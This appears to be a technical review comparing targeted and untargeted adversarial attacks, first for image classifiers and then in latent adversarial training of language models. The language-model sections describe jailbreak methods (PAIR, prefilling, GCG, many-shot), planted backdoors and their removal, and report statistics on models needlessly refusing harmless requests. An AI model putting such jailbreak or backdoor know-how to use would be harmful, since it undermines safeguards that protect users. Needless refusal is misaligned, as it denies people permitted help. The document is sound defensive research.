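The model from Xie and colleagues leads by 15 points under a 100-step attack toward random targets. That lead disappears under 100 untargeted steps, and both large models classify only about one image in fourteen correctly. The random-target attack lowered the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' model by 20.6 points from its clean level, while the untargeted attack lowered it by 55. The random-target attack, the kind used to make the model's training images, therefore caused fewer than two fifths as many errors as an untargeted attack of the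 same length.

Testing a model with the attack used in training makes it look more robust than it is, because the test checks only the kinds of change that training covered. With 1,000 classes, a random target is rarely one that the image could plausibly be mistaken for. For a given photograph, the chance that none of the five most plausible wrong classes is ever the target over 110 epochs is about 58%. The network also trains on other photographs of the same class, some with those targets, but most of its training is against attacks toward unrelated classes. A random-target test uses the same mix of targets, whereas an untargeted attack mainly pushes the image toward the most likely wrong class, which was seldom the target in training.

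Wang and Zhang's models may in turn have a slight advantage in the untargeted columns, because their training attack also aimed at the runner-up class. A neutral comparison would need attacks that neither model had trained on.

The two training methods also required very different amounts of computation. Thirty attack steps and a weight update take 31 gradient computations per image, compared with three for Wang and Zhang's method. They trained their ResNet-50 on eight GPUs in about two days. Wang and Zhang suggest both the matching test attack and the much larger amount of computation as explanations for the 15-point gap.

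The number of steps probably explains part of it. When the random-target attack went from ten to 100 steps, Wang and Zhang's ResNet-152 lost about 20 points, while the model from Xie and colleagues lost only 11. This would be expected if training on a two-step attack leaves more weaknesses for a long attack to find. The altered labels are another difference, and Wang and Zhang report that their ImageNet training went very badly without them.

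The table shows that a high score against random targets is a poor guide to accuracy against untargeted attacks. It can't show which target trains the better model, because the number of steps differed too. Two steps towards the most confusing class gave the same untargeted accuracy as 30 steps towards random targets, with a tenth of the computation per image. This seems to favour the most confusing class, but nobody knows how it would have done with 30 steps, or how random targets would have done with two.

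### Changing only the target

*Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (2023) reports a cleaner experiment, which changed the attack from untargeted to random-target PGD in three multi-step training methods on CIFAR-10. The methods were the ordinary one from Mądry and colleagues, TRADES, and the paper's own, which gives attacked images separate classes. An attacked cat, for example, belongs to an "attacked cat" class. The network therefore has 20 outputs instead of ten, and the program merges each class with its attacked counterpart to get the final answer.

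| Training method | AutoAttack, untargeted training | AutoAttack, random-target training | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multi-step training | 51.5% | 45.9% | nearly +3 points |
| TRADES | 53.1% | 52.3% | +1.1 points |
| Separate classes for attacked images | 44.1% | 40.1% | +2.8 points |

Random targets made every model less robust and slightly more accurate on clean images. For ordinary training, the 5.6-point drop in robustness is far larger than the sampling error, which is about half a point for each score on 10,000 test images. The drop for TRADES is small enough to be due to chance.

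Of the three versions of the method with separate classes, the one trained with the least likely class as the target had the highest clean accuracy, 95.7%, and the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack, 34.4%. The least likely class also did worst in Wang and Zhang's one-step training with a random start, so more steps do not seem to make up for a target that is hard to reach.

The paper kept random targets for its own method, which mainly aimed to preserve clean accuracy, and concluded that they do not help the other two methods. It did not compare random targets with untargeted training at a slightly smaller budget. Weaker attacks of any kind tend to leave clean accuracy higher, so that training might have gained the same three points of clean accuracy while losing less robustness.

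These results may also understate the effect on ImageNet. A random wrong class is the most confusing one for one image in nine when there are ten classes, but for only one in 999 when there are 1,000. But Kurakin and colleagues found that even the least-likely-class attack was strong against undefended ImageNet models, so which attack trains better models could depend on the size of the dataset. A search found no experiment that changes only the target in multi-step ImageNet training.

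### Several targets at once

An untargeted attack misses some of a model's errors even when it takes many steps. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that its strongest CIFAR-10 model had 61.1% accuracy under untargeted PGD with 200 steps and 20 random starts, but 56.3% when the attack targeted each class in turn. Limited compute keeps untargeted attacks short during training, so they presumably miss more errors.

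Training on every target would take a lot of computation, but ten steps toward each of the two wrong classes with the highest logits would need only 21 gradient computations per image, compared with 11 for ten untargeted steps. Gowal and colleagues found that attacking just two targets clearly beat ordinary PGD on three of the four CIFAR-10 models they tested. But they used this attack only to test models, and the search found no multi-step training method built on it.

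### Targets chosen for fairness between classes

More recently, researchers have returned to targeted training to address a different problem. Adversarial training protects some classes much better than others, which average accuracy under attack hides. *FAIR-TAT* (Medi, Jung and Keuper, 2024) points out that distinctive classes gain the most, while classes that are hard to recognise fall behind.

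Medi and colleagues train on targeted attacks and draw the target according to how often the model wrongly predicts each class. If a model often mistakes other animals for cats, for example, "cat" gets a different share of the attacks than it would in a uniform draw. They report that, compared with uniform random targets in the same training method, their choice preserved overall accuracy and improved accuracy on the worst class. Both versions use targeted attacks, so the comparison isolates the effect of how the target is chosen.

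*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (Sun, Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) examines unequal robustness between classes under untargeted attacks. These attacks have no chosen target class, but the altered images still move toward some classes more than others. Classes also differ in how many attack steps it takes to push an image out of them. Sun and colleagues think both imbalances contribute to the unequal robustness.

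They adjust the strength of the attack for each class, so the altered images end up near the decision boundary, and add a constraint that spreads the attacks evenly over the wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette (a small subset of ImageNet), accuracy on the worst class was 5 to 10 points higher than with other methods.

One approach evens out the wrong classes, while the other worked better with an uneven choice than a uniform one. These results may not conflict, because the approaches start from different attacks. Sun and colleagues also changed the attack's strength, so we can't credit their gain to the targets alone. Neither result shows that targeted training would beat a good untargeted method on average robustness.

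### Current practice

Untargeted PGD remains the usual training attack. Wei and colleagues (2025) write that researchers generally use this version, which raises the loss on the true label, for the inner maximisation.

Public rankings are of limited help with this question. The best known, RobustBench, orders models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is a very large WideResNet with 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.3% under AutoAttack at a budget of 8. RobustBench lists each model's two accuracies, architecture, publication and whether training used extra data, but not the training attack, so a high rank by itself doesn't show what kind of target that attack used.

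ImageNet models have changed a lot since 2018. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used robust versions of three newer architectures, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, each trained for 300 epochs with strong data augmentation. The ranking now uses a budget of 4 instead of 16. The 30 ImageNet models that Bunzel examined average 46.7% under AutoAttack. Much of the gap between that average and the 7% in Wang and Zhang's table must come from the smaller budget, so the gap is a poor measure of progress.

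Testing has also changed. AutoAttack combines an untargeted attack on the cross-entropy loss with attacks toward the nine wrong classes that score highest on the clean image. Croce and Hein chose this design because the targeted versions were stronger in nearly all their comparisons. On ImageNet, these nine are the classes similar to the correct one, which random targeting seldom picks. A model now fails on a photo of a sled dog if an attack makes it predict a similar breed, even if it resists every attack toward "airplane".

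## How should a model trained this way be tested?

A model's accuracy under its own one-step training attack is a poor measure of its robustness, because a model with useless gradients can score the same as a robust one. When Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on the one-step least-likely-class attack, accuracy under that attack at a budget of 16 rose from 29.5% to 73.9%. Under the multi-step version, a model trained the same way reached only 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an undefended model.

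Carlini and colleagues warn against testing only with the attack used in training, even if it is the strongest one known. That attack is probably no longer the strongest against a model trained to resist it. They add that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed FGSM to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks, not as a serious test of robustness.

### Checking that the attack works

Most of the warning signs in earlier sections come from one principle. If an attacker gains options and loses none, the attack should do at least as much damage as before. If it does less, the attack is failing to find the most damaging inputs available, and the measured accuracy overstates the model's robustness.

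An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under attack should never exceed accuracy on clean images. Kurakin and colleagues divided accuracy under attack by clean accuracy and said that a working attack should never give a ratio above 1. A ratio just below 1 doesn't show that a model is robust, though. Their largest adversarially trained networks came close to 1 under one-step attacks, but none did under multi-step attacks. Comparing results image by image also helps, because an average can hide cases where the attack corrected a misclassification. A tester can exclude these cases by counting an image as robust only if the model classifies both the clean and the attacked version correctly. This lowers an inflated score but doesn't correct for gradient masking.

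A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so accuracy should never rise as the budget grows, and it should eventually fall to the level of guessing. With a budget of 128, an attacker can turn every image into the same gray square, and a CIFAR-10 model can be right on only one class in ten. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the budget until the attack always succeeds.

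Accuracy that rises with the attack budget is a sign of a poor attack, but not necessarily of label leaking. Kurakin and colleagues' undefended Inception v3 had 27.2% accuracy under the one-step least-likely-class attack at budgets of 4 and 8, and 29.5% at 16. This network had never trained on attacked images, so the longer step probably just overshot.

An attacker who has the weights can also run any transferred attack, so transferred attacks should not do better than the best white-box attack. But Tramèr and colleagues' adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 had a higher error rate with perturbations from undefended networks (30% to 31%) than with perturbations from its own gradients (21.4%). To test for this, Carlini and colleagues advise computing the transferred attack on a network as similar as possible to the one under test.

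The same reasoning applies to attacks that use no gradients. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence with a reported accuracy of 52.4%. Their two improved versions of PGD reduced accuracy to 40.0% and 32.3%, while Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps the useful ones, reduced it to 20.4%. Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because gradient-free attacks do badly against models with random components. The transfer check can also miss weaknesses, since Wang and Zhang's models passed it but still lost at least half of their reported robustness.

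A random first step can strengthen a one-step attack even on undefended networks. Tramèr and colleagues found that it raised the error rate by 6 to 10 points on the three undefended networks they tested, and by 16 and 38 points on their two adversarially trained networks. The warning sign is therefore a much larger rise than on an undefended network of the same design.

Adding steps should also make the attack stronger until it converges. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate stays the same. Very short attacks are risky, since Pan's three-step PGD missed a collapse that ten steps revealed.

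Carlini and colleagues stress that a bad defence can pass all these checks. They also recommend an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence. Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow this advice sometimes overestimated robustness.

### Counting leaked labels

Comparing average accuracies shows that an attack is helping the model, but not how many labels leaked. A direct count needs the same attack run twice:

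1. Classify the clean images and record the model's predictions.
2. Attack each image using its true label, and record whether the model is right.
3. Repeat the attack with the predicted label, keeping the budget, the steps and any random noise the same.
4. Count the images that the model classifies correctly in the true-label run and wrongly in the predicted-label run.

The two runs can differ only on the clean errors, so the tester only needs to attack those images twice.

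Subtracting one accuracy from the other can understate label leaking, because the predicted-label attack also corrects some mistakes. Suppose a model misclassifies 1,000 clean images. The true-label attack corrects 300 of them and the predicted-label attack corrects 250, with 50 images in both groups. The accuracies differ by only 50 images, but labels leaked for the 250 images that only the true-label attack corrected. The 50 images that both attacks corrected don't count, because the model can classify them correctly without the true label.

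Kurakin and colleagues counted 79 leaked labels on MNIST, probably by comparing against a label-free attack other than the predicted-label one. Networks of this kind averaged only about 78 clean errors, so nearly every error would have had to leak under the predicted-label attack.

This count also misses any label signal on images that the model already classifies correctly. He and colleagues' random-label test covers those.

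### Are targeted attacks stronger?

Published papers disagree about whether targeted or untargeted attacks are stronger, but most of this disagreement disappears once the attacker's task is stated exactly. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, call targeted attacks much weaker.

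Let $r_t$ be the size of the smallest change that makes the model predict wrong class $t$. An ideal untargeted attack needs only the smallest of these values, and so does an ideal attacker who may try every class. For a random target, the expected change is their average, and for the hardest target it is the largest:

$$\min_t r_t \;\le\; \text{average of } r_t \;\le\; \max_t r_t$$

Carlini and Wagner measured these perturbation sizes on undefended networks as vector lengths, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Their attack succeeded every time.

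| Attacker's task | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| A random wrong class | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| The hardest class (CIFAR-10) or the least likely (ImageNet) | 0.51 | 2.22 |

On ImageNet, making the model output a random class took a change three times as large as the one needed to cause any error, and making it output the least likely class took a change seven times as large. Carlini and Wagner call targeted attacks more powerful in the sense that forcing a given answer is harder than causing any error. Because targeted attacks need larger changes, they succeed on fewer images when the size of the change is limited.

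One-step attacks are especially bad at making a model predict a chosen class. Carlini and Wagner tested FGSM on ImageNet, using the perturbation size that worked best for each image. Untargeted FGSM always caused an error, but targeted FGSM produced a randomly chosen target class on only 2% of the images and never produced the least likely class.

The competition instead tested attacks against defences that the teams could not access. Teams submitted programs that altered 5,000 images, with perturbation budgets from 4 to 16. An untargeted attack scored a point for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack scored only if the defence predicted the assigned class. The best untargeted attack scored 78% and the best targeted attack 40%. The team that won both attack tracks saw no transfer of its targeted examples, so it aimed them at widely used networks. Every targeted attack had a worst-case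 score of zero, meaning that at least one defence never predicted the assigned class.

Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, tried to settle the dispute with experiments and sided with the competition report. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, PGD toward random classes left 44.9% accuracy, while untargeted PGD left 10.9%. That is good evidence about random targets, but Lindqvist didn't test an attacker who tries several target classes. Lindqvist also misread the competition's "worst case", which referred to the hardest defence, as the hardest target class.

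Some of Lindqvist's other results look like failed attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack toward random classes left accuracy at 84.0%, compared with 84.3% on clean images, although Carlini and Wagner reported success on every CIFAR-10 image. A higher-confidence version raised accuracy to 85.7%, above its level on clean images.

The next table sets the claims side by side and adds Croce and Hein's comparison, in which targeted attacks came out stronger.

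| Source | Task of the targeted attack | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | Reach one class with a change of any size | That class | Always succeeded, but with larger changes |
| Kurakin and colleagues, competition | Reach one class on an unseen model | That class | 40%, against 78% untargeted |
| Lindqvist | Move toward one random class | Any wrong class | 44.9% accuracy left, against 10.9% |
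| Croce and Hein | Move toward nine classes in turn | Any wrong class | Usually lower accuracy than untargeted |

In testing, a targeted attack should aim at one class but count any misclassification as an error. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) explicitly take this approach in *Adversarial Frontiers*. Trying many classes this way often finds more errors than an untargeted attack, which in practice misses some.

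### What AutoAttack does

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

- An untargeted version of PGD raises the cross-entropy loss for 100 steps. It starts with a large step size and halves it when progress stalls, returning to the best point so far.
- The same method then aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, with a different loss.
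- FAB, also aimed at nine classes, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between the true class and the target.
- Square Attack makes up to 5,000 random tries.

Croce and Hein start from images that the model classifies correctly, so label leaking can't push the score above clean accuracy. The loss in the targeted version of PGD deals with a form of gradient masking. With $z_{(k)}$ as the $k$-th largest logit, it is

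$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})}.$$

For logits of 10, 7, 4 and 2, where the first belongs to the true class and the second to the target class, the loss is $-3/7$. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the loss unchanged, but it can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. One CIFAR-10 defence had 89.5% accuracy under the untargeted cross-entropy attack and 0.0% under the targeted one.

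That example changes both the loss and the target. For a fairer comparison, Croce and Hein ran untargeted and targeted versions of the same attack. The untargeted version used five random starts, and the targeted version used nine target classes. Outside MNIST, the targeted version gave lower accuracy for 35 of 36 models with PGD and 29 of 32 with FAB. The table shows some of the PGD results.

| Model | Budget | Untargeted | Nine targets | Difference (points) |
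|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 46.0% | 44.3% | −1.8 |
| Wong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 46.6% | 43.2% | −3.4 |
| Wang and Zhang, first model, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 40.3% | 33.6% | −6.7 |
| Wang and Zhang, second model, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 36.6% | 29.7% | −6.9 |
| A PGD-trained ImageNet model | 4 | 32.0% | 27.7% | −4.3 |

Across the 24 CIFAR-10 models tested at a budget of 8, the median drop was about 2.8 points with PGD and 0.4 with FAB. The largest drop was 12.5 points, with PGD. Three models had drops of more than 11 points, and all three were more than 20 points less accurate under AutoAttack than originally reported. A large gap between the two versions may therefore be another warning sign.

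The drop probably occurs because an untargeted run can move toward the wrong class, as Gowal and colleagues demonstrated. The targeted version also gets nine runs instead of five, which may explain part of the difference. The extra runs can't explain all of it, because targeted PGD was still weaker on six of nine MNIST models. Croce and Hein also had a practical reason for using targeted FAB. At every step, untargeted FAB needs a gradient for each class, or 1,000 on ImageNet, while the targeted version needs gradients for only the true class and the target.

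### The standard in 2026

AutoAttack is still the standard test. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues wrote that RobustBench's ranking relies on it, and in September *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) called it the benchmark's current standard tool. Researchers also use it outside the rankings. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) applies it at several budgets. But Croce and Hein proposed it only as a minimum test for new defences.

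Scionis and colleagues object that AutoAttack tests one perturbation budget at a time, doesn't estimate how far its result is from the worst case, and uses a fixed amount of computation. Their alternative searches for the smallest change to each image that causes an error, which gives accuracy at every budget from one set of runs. They combine several such attacks within a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes through the model, counting forward and backward passes separately. AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes.

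With 12,000 passes and a limit on the change to each pixel, the new combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 models that had not been used to choose it. The improvement was small. AutoAttack already scored at least 98.3% on all 13, on a scale where 100% means matching the best result of any attack in the collection at every budget.

The combination relies far less on targets than AutoAttack does. Scionis and colleagues built it by repeatedly adding whichever run helped most for the compute it used. When they limited the change to each pixel, 8,700 of the 12,000 passes went to random restarts and only 100 to targeted runs. When they limited the overall length of the change instead, 4,700 passes went to targeted runs. Targeting several classes is therefore one good way to find errors that a single untargeted run misses, but many random starts can sometimes find them too.

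## Does the same choice arise when training language models?

Developers of language models face the same choice of target, but an attack can't change text slightly, as it can with pixels, because a language model reads and writes text as discrete tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and each layer then computes further lists called activations. A training attack can follow the gradient to change a prompt's embeddings or activations, usually with a limit on the size of the change.

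### The two losses on an answer

Let $y$ be the desired answer to a prompt $x$, $\tilde y$ a specific unwanted answer, and $\delta$ the change to the embeddings or activations. The two attacks are

$$\text{untargeted: } \max_{\delta}\; -\log P(y \mid x, \delta), \qquad \text{targeted: } \min_{\delta}\; -\log P(\tilde y \mid x, \delta).$$

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each loss is a sum over tokens.

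Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the desired answer is "Canberra", and the unwanted answer is "Sydney". The table compares two invented perturbations.

| Perturbation | P("Canberra") | P("Sydney") | P(anything else) | Loss on "Canberra" | Loss on "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.81 |
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.90 | 0.22 |

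An untargeted attack prefers A and a targeted attack prefers B. Whichever it uses, training then raises the probability of "Canberra" under the perturbation.

A classifier's errors all come from a fixed list of classes, but a language model can produce an enormous number of wrong answers, most of them nonsense. An untargeted attack, which only makes the desired answer less likely, may therefore produce garbled text. This matters for safety training, where the desired answer to a harmful request is a refusal. Developers mainly fear that the model will comply, and an untargeted attack may never produce compliance.

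### Untargeted latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) attacks a model's activations during training. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used the untargeted form in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They didn't expect real attackers to reach the activations, but they hoped this training would protect a model from failures its developers had not foreseen, such as backdoors.

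In their text-generation experiments, they first trained Llama-2-7b-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples and planted eight backdoors. They then trained it on desirable examples only, while attacking the activations at the fourth of 32 layers, and measured how well it forgot the undesirable text and the backdoors. They compared this method with two baselines, attacking the embeddings and randomly changing the activations.

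The results were mixed. On one dataset, LAT made models forget undesirable text better than embedding attacks did for the same loss on desirable text, and on the other the methods were about equal. LAT removed backdoors better on one dataset and worse on the other, and every method, including LAT, strengthened a backdoor in some runs. In a separate test with a text classifier, LAT beat embedding attacks by only about 1% on a combined measure of ordinary performance and robustness. Casper and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and left targeted attacks to future work.

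### Adding a target

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, took up the targeted form a few months later. For jailbreaks, their attack minimises

$$-\log P(\tilde y \mid x,\delta) \;-\; \log\big(1-P(y \mid x,\delta)\big),$$

where $\tilde y$ is a harmful answer and $y$ a refusal. The first term pulls the model toward the harmful answer and the second pushes it away from the refusal, so this "targeted" attack also has an untargeted part. The training loss swaps $y$ and $\tilde y$, and a further term preserves the model's behaviour on harmless prompts.

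They attacked four layers at once. They attacked only the prompt positions because the attack and the training loss use different answers. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-instruct, averaged over three runs for the trained models. Refusal training uses the same kind of training loss without an attack. The last column adds attacks on both the embeddings and the activations.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding attacks and targeted LAT |
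|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (a second model rewrites the request) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling (the attacker supplies the start of the answer) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG (an automated search for a suffix) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The first four rows show how often each jailbreak succeeded. The trained model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, but scored 2.6 points lower on MMLU than the refusal-trained model. The table can't separate the effect of LAT from that of the embedding attacks. On Llama-2, where Sheshadri and colleagues also tested embedding attacks alone, adding LAT improved average robustness.

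They then repeated the Llama-3 experiment with an untargeted attack, which only made the refusal less likely. This is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of attack on language models. Training with the untargeted attack did less damage to general performance than training with the targeted one. The resulting model was similarly or slightly less robust to most jailbreaks, but much less robust to prefilling and GCG. This may be because these two jailbreaks push the model to begin a compliant answer, as the targeted training attack does.

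Targeted LAT also removed backdoors that ordinary preference training left in place. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five models with known backdoors and used a separate model to score how harmless their answers were. With the trigger present, one model scored −8.7 after preference training alone and 2.7 when they added LAT. They didn't need to know the trigger, only roughly what kind of answer it produced. Casper and colleagues' attack didn't require even that, but it removed backdoors less reliably. The two studies used different models and backdoors, so the target may not fully explain the difference.

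In a third application, the unwanted answer was text that the model should forget. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, then retrained each model repeatedly on two examples of the forgotten material. This recovered 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it, so the targeted attack made the knowledge harder to restore, though most of it still came back.

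### The attack's target and the training loss

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) attacked the embeddings instead, mainly to save computation. R2D2, an earlier method that searches over tokens, needs about 2,570 forward and backward passes for each adversarial example, while their ten-step attack needs 20.

The attack in their method, CAT, is purely targeted and makes a harmful answer $\tilde y$ more likely. The training loss has three parts:

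$$\underbrace{-\log P(y \mid x,\delta)}_{\text{toward the safe answer}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log P(\tilde y \mid x,\delta)}_{\text{away from the harmful one}} \;+\; \underbrace{-\log P(y_u \mid x_u)}_{\text{ordinary answers}}$$

Here $x_u$ and $y_u$ are an ordinary request and its answer, with no perturbation. The same $\delta$ appears in the first two terms. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that the first term could use an untargeted attack against the safe answer and the second term could use a targeted one, but they leave this to future work.

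The second term has no lower limit, so making the harmful answer less likely still lowers the loss even when that answer is already unlikely. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this term tended to dominate, and that models trained too far on it stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore greatly weakened the term's effect beyond a cut-off.

Their second method, CAPO, keeps the targeted attack but changes the training loss. It compares the safe and harmful answers through

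$$h = \log\frac{P(y \mid x,\delta)}{P_0(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(\tilde y \mid x,\delta)}{P_0(\tilde y \mid x)},$$

where $P_0$ comes from the original model without a perturbation, and penalises the squared distance between $h$ and $1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.25$, the value used for the model Gemma, training aims for $h = 2$. The odds of the safe answer over the harmful one, under attack, should then be about 7.4 times the original odds without an attack. Going further raises the loss, so the model has a reason to stop.

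The results for Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, illustrate how much the training method matters when the attack stays targeted. Xhonneux and colleagues measured needless refusals with 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, as the harmful requests in training were.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | GCG success | PAIR success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.5% | 25% | 40% | 69.4% |
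| CAT | 65% | 5% | 40% | 67.3% |
| CAPO | 90% | 0% | 0% | 67.2% |

CAPO refused far fewer harmless requests than CAT and was more robust to both jailbreaks. The two methods also differ in training data and settings, so the loss may not explain the whole gap, but using a targeted attack clearly doesn't alone determine how often a model refuses harmless requests. The jailbreak tests used only 40 prompts, so each prompt accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

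The attack used in training was essential. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with the CAPO loss but no attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points. With ten attack steps it fell from 70% to 17.5%, and with a single step it fell by 62.5 points. One step worked at least as well as ten on this measure, despite the failures of one-step training on images. GCG changes the text rather than the embeddings, so the models were tested on a different attack from the one used in training. But GCG was the only jailbreak they tested on the one-step model.

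They also checked for useless gradients. Without a limit on the perturbation, the embedding attack broke every model, as it should if the gradients are useful. Across models, the loss under the embedding attack correlated almost perfectly with the loss under GCG ($r = 0.99$), which suggests that the embedding attack is a good guide to GCG and needs less compute. However, the reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models.

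### Attacks without a target answer

Later work has kept the basic method and widened the choice of attack. Some methods use no answer in the attack. In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) take the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, keep only the components that vary least between prompts, and subtract these from the activations of a harmful prompt. This removes much of what leads the model to refuse, and they then train the model to refuse anyway. Because adversarial training often causes needless refusals, they also adjust the activations of harmless prompts that look harmful, and they do this while the model is in use.

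In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that targeted LAT is too narrow because training against attacks that aim for fixed harmful answers covers only one way of failing, while real jailbreaks lead to many, such as role-play or answers written as code. Their attack learns a set of changes to an early layer and measures the average shift each one causes in a deeper layer. It maximises the nuclear norm of these shifts, which is higher when the shifts are large and differ from one another. For example, two perpendicular shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 2, while two identical ones have a nuclear norm of about 1.41.

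This is not an untargeted attack in the usual sense, because it doesn't raise the loss on the refusal. The next table compares it with targeted LAT. The jailbreak score is the average harmfulness score across seven kinds of jailbreak, where lower is safer. Needless refusals are refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and general ability is the average accuracy on three standard tests.

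| Model and training | Jailbreak score | Needless refusals | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 29.4 | 5.6% | 79.4% |
| Targeted LAT | 10.2 | 21.5% | 75.1% |
| Target-free | 4.1 | 12.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 15.7 | 10.0% | 63.9% |
| Targeted LAT | 6.6 | 38.4% | 61.9% |
| Target-free | 4.2 | 19.5% | 63.1% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 50.8 | 1.2% | 58.1% |
| Targeted LAT | 12.7 | 4.7% | 56.8% |
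| Target-free | 5.3 | 4.2% | 57.3% |

The target-free attack did better on all three measures for all three models. Targeted LAT made Llama-3 refuse nearly four times as many harmless prompts as before. This problem had not shown up in Sheshadri and colleagues' test, which used simpler harmless requests. On Llama-3, about two thirds of the target-free method's advantage against jailbreaks came from one jailbreak, which disguises requests as code.

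Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of the perturbations. In a further experiment on Qwen, training with the 64 most dissimilar perturbations worked as well as training with all 512, and both beat training with a single targeted one. But they didn't test many perturbations with different target answers, or a single untargeted one, so the gain could come from having many perturbations rather than from dropping the target.

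Targeted attacks are also still used. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) aims the attack at answers that conflict with desired personality traits. Its training set has only 66 statements about traits and no harmful examples, so a target doesn't have to be a harmful answer. Some methods combine attacks on embeddings with attacks on tokens. One of them, MixAT, improves on embedding attacks alone at a similar running time, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026).

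### Could a model recognise the perturbation?

A search found no measurement of label leaking in language models. Leaking there would mean that the model uses information about the desired answer that the attack put into the perturbation. In CAT, the safe answer is the same sentence for every harmful prompt, so the perturbation can leak little about which answer is right. But both CAT and the method of Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the harmful prompts, so the presence of a perturbation reveals that a prompt is harmful, and a model could learn to refuse whenever it detects one.

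The CAT models must have learned more than that, because they also resisted jailbreaks written in ordinary text, which contain no such perturbation. But this shortcut could still inflate their robustness to the training attack. Chen and colleagues' method removes it by also perturbing harmless prompts and training the model to answer them as it did originally. They didn't test whether this is why their method leads to fewer needless refusals.

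Models can learn to detect changes to their activations. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a vector representing a concept to their activations. The best model detected up to 95.5% of such changes for concepts not used in training, with no false alarms on unaltered inputs. But the changes also swayed the trained models more easily, by 4 to 25 points on a set of factual questions. The experiment trained detection directly, so it doesn't show that adversarial training produces this ability.

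The random-label test that He and colleagues used on image classifiers would also apply to language models. An experimenter could compute an untargeted perturbation against a wrong answer, such as "Sydney", and check whether the model then gives that answer more often instead of less.
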